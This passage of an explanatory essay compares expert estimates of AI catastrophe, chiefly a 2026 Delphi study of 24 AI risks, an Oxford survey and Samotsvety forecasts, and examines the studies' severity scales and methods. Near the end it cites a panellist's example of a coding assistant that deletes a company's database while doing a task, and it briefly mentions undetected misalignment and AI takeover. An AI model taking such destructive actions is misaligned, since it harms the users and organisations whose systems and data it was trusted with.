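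Six people are too few to represent any wider group, and they did not spend long on the task. In the comments on *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, the forum version of the post, one commenter called the exercise "pretty casual" and said it was easy to imagine a version with ten or a hundred times more effort.

### A scale with ten kinds of harm

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland put far more work into *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries published in June 2026. The researchers ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. To qualify, participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive publications on AI risk or governance.

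The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale defined every level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
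|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

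According to MIT FutureTech, which led the study, experts had to use the highest level that applied if several kinds of harm were possible. A disaster that killed nobody but cost $200 billion therefore counted as catastrophic, as did a worldwide loss of privacy.

The points for the catastrophic level give the probability of more than a million deaths, because the scale has no higher level. This level includes everything up to extinction, so it merges the Oxford survey's three thresholds. Someone who expected AI to kill two million people would put their points in the same place as someone who expected it to kill everyone.

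### What the experts answered

Experts made their estimates under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices but take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 for seven of the 24 risks. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press report on the study, supplies the first figure for environmental harm and the second for false information.

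| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Five stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

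Misalignment, which the study describes as AI acting against human goals or ethical standards, is the closest of the 24 to the Oxford survey's AI row. Its estimate was roughly half as high with mitigation. One panellist thought much of the reduction would come from slower AI progress and from rules forcing laboratories to adopt basic security. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

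Panellists also disagreed about what misalignment would look like by 2030. One expected AI to be capable of sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and thought its misalignment might go undetected. Another expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a goal such as profit, to cause many smaller failures. A third doubted that AI tools were advanced enough to form goals of their own.

These figures are means, whereas the Oxford figures are medians. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how many points to give the catastrophic level, so the medians may well have been lower than the means, as they were for Samotsvety's forecasters.

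### Money and deaths in the same category

News coverage sometimes presented the results as forecasts of deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened by giving a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would either become dangerously good at making weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". The first sentence did not indicate that a purely financial loss could qualify, though the article gave the full definition further down.

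The result for environmental harm shows that this reading can mislead. The category covers damage from the energy use of data centres and from the manufacture of AI hardware. Experts gave it about the same chance of a catastrophic outcome as misalignment, 17%. They presumably had financial or ecological damage in mind, since they can hardly have thought data centres that likely to kill a million people by 2030.

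Panellists' written comments confirm that money alone could decide a rating. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. Panellists commenting on scams and cyberattacks treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, since it adds up to $100 billion over five years, and argued that losses had already passed that rate. Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for one year, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a future that was flourishing overall.

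The Forecasting Research Institute equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion. By this rough comparison, a million deaths equal $2.2 trillion, 22 times the study's financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

An expert who gave 21.5% to the catastrophic level could have put the chance of a million deaths anywhere from zero to 21.5%, because that level also includes huge financial losses. An expert who saw a 20% chance of a huge financial loss and a 1.5% chance of a million deaths, with no overlap, would give the same answer as one who saw a 21.5% chance of a million deaths and never considered financial losses.

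It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would have to cause. A reader of *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a co-author's forum post about the study, wondered how much the estimates would change if they covered every source of risk. If the answer was "not much", the reader suggested, AI might have become associated with existing dangers. A panellist had been similarly unsure whether to compare each harm with a world without AI. Cybercrime would be expensive in that world too, so an expert who counted all losses from attacks that used AI would give a higher figure than one who counted only the losses AI added.

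This also affects the study's policy argument. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That argument is very strong if the 10% refers to a million deaths, but weaker if much of it stands for fraud losses that would have occurred anyway.

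### Why the 24 risks have no meaningful total

With 18 risks at 10% or more, it is tempting to conclude that some catastrophe is almost certain. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10% chance and the other six had 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 89%:

1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6 ≈ 0.89

Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because they did not assess the joint probability and expect the outcomes to be correlated. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, adds that the categories overlap. If every estimate referred to the same disaster, the total would be only 21.5%, the highest figure on the list.

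The risk categories overlap heavily. Suppose a company rushes out an AI model to beat a rival, no regulator stops it, and terrorists use it to make a virus that kills two million people. That disaster could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. One panellist gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing catastrophe because it leads to other harms, such as racing between developers.

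Saeri and colleagues also stress that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A 10% estimate from this panel expresses how likely the experts think a catastrophe is. It can't be a frequency, because there are no comparable periods in which to count catastrophes. A small change in the scale could also move a risk from one side of 10% to the other. The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether those experts are right.

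The experts may have been too pessimistic. They specialise in AI risk and have no established record as forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Each expert also rated only the areas they had chosen to work on, where their concern might be greatest.

Saeri and colleagues partially check their results against forecasting platforms and report agreement to within a factor of ten. This is a loose test, since estimates of 2.2% and 21.5% would count as agreeing. They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. In 2024, one of Samotsvety's forecasters quoted the question as giving a 25% chance of this by 2032. The question's death threshold is a thousand times lower than the Delphi study's, but its financial threshold is twice as high, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

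### Converting 92 years into ten

The Oxford respondents gave a 10% chance for the 92 years from 2008 to 2100. To compare this with a shorter forecast, the simplest method assumes that the risk is the same every year. If p is the probability over 92 years, the probability over t years is:

1 − (1 − p)^(t/92)

For AI, this gives about 1.1% per decade and 0.6% per five years. Samotsvety's 10% is about nine times the ten-year figure, and the Delphi study's 17% for misalignment is about 30 times the five-year figure.

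The same conversion for two other rows shows whether forecasters had simply become gloomier about everything:

| Cause of a million deaths | Oxford median, to 2100 | Spread evenly, per decade | Samotsvety, next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 98% | 35% | 23% |
| Natural pandemics | 60% | 9.5% | 22% |
| AI | 10% | 1.1% | 10% |

Samotsvety's figure for war is lower than the converted Oxford figure, and its figure for pandemics is a little over twice as high. General pessimism therefore cannot explain why Samotsvety's figure for AI is nine times as high as Oxford's.

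Much of the difference may come from the assumption of an even spread. That assumption is reasonable for pandemics, which have struck throughout history, but poor for superintelligent AI, which cannot cause deaths until it exists. A respondent in 2008 might have put the chance of a disaster at zero before 2030, 8% between 2030 and 2060, and 2% after that. This respondent would have answered 10%, but the converted figure of 1.1% would be too high for the first two decades and too low for the next three.

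The two 10% figures do not contradict each other. Someone could have given the Oxford answer in 2008 and Samotsvety's answer in 2024 without changing their mind if they had placed nearly all of the century's danger in the years from 2024 to 2034, though few people in 2008 can have been so specific.

Later forecasts for higher death tolls differ on how the risk is spread over time. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' medians for an AI catastrophe implied a yearly risk about 30 times higher between 2030 and 2050 than before 2030. The 2026 expert panel's medians imply a nearly constant risk of 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points a year throughout the century. A steady rate is also more plausible for accidents that kill about 50 people, the lower death toll in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 questions, because AI systems that could cause such accidents are already in use.

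Extending Samotsvety's forecast to 2100 avoids some of these problems. The chance of a disaster by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2034, so 10% is the minimum. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, the chance by 2100 would be 55%. But one of the forecasters cited a Metaculus estimate that half of AI catastrophes would happen by 2035. If that held for disasters with a million deaths, the chance would be about 20%. Either way, Samotsvety's estimate for the century would be higher than the Oxford median, provided both groups were forecasting the same event.

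### Single years and human misuse

The Oxford survey counted all deaths from superintelligent AI over the century, while Samotsvety required more than a million deaths in one year. An AI that killed 150,000 people a year for ten years would meet the Oxford threshold but not Samotsvety's.

This stricter rule matters a lot for war. One forecaster noted that the war in Ukraine had killed about 200,000 people in two years, and another that the Rwandan genocide had killed about 800,000 in 100 days, still below the threshold. The rule probably explains part of the drop from 35% to 23%. It would matter less for an AI that attacked all of humanity at once. The rule can only lower Samotsvety's figure for AI, so the gap between the two estimates would be wider without it.

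Samotsvety's estimate also includes human misuse of AI, which raises it relative to the Oxford figure. The Oxford row covered people killed by superintelligent AI. Samotsvety did not require the AI to be superintelligent and let one disaster count under several headings. If AI invented a biological weapon and an army used it in a world war, the disaster would count under AI, biological weapons and war.

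The forecaster who gave 40% attributed 12 of those percentage points to futures without superintelligence, which the Oxford wording would exclude. The other 28 included wars fought with AI as well as takeovers by AI, so this person's answer to the Oxford question could have been far below 28%. Another forecaster was unsure whether wars caused by AI belonged in the AI row, so two people with the same expectations might have given very different answers.

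The Delphi study only partly separates misuse from other dangers. Its category for weapons and cyberattacks covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Its "dangerous capabilities" category, which has the highest figure, covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and technical failures. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon, a case that could belong in both categories.

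Misalignment excludes most deliberate misuse but covers far more than a hostile superintelligence. One panellist gave the example of a coding assistant that deleted a company's database while trying to complete a task, and added that the same mistake in an aviation authority's records would cause mayhem. If similar failures cost businesses $100 billion over five years, they would count as a catastrophe from misalignment, even if nobody died and no AI had come close to superintelligence.
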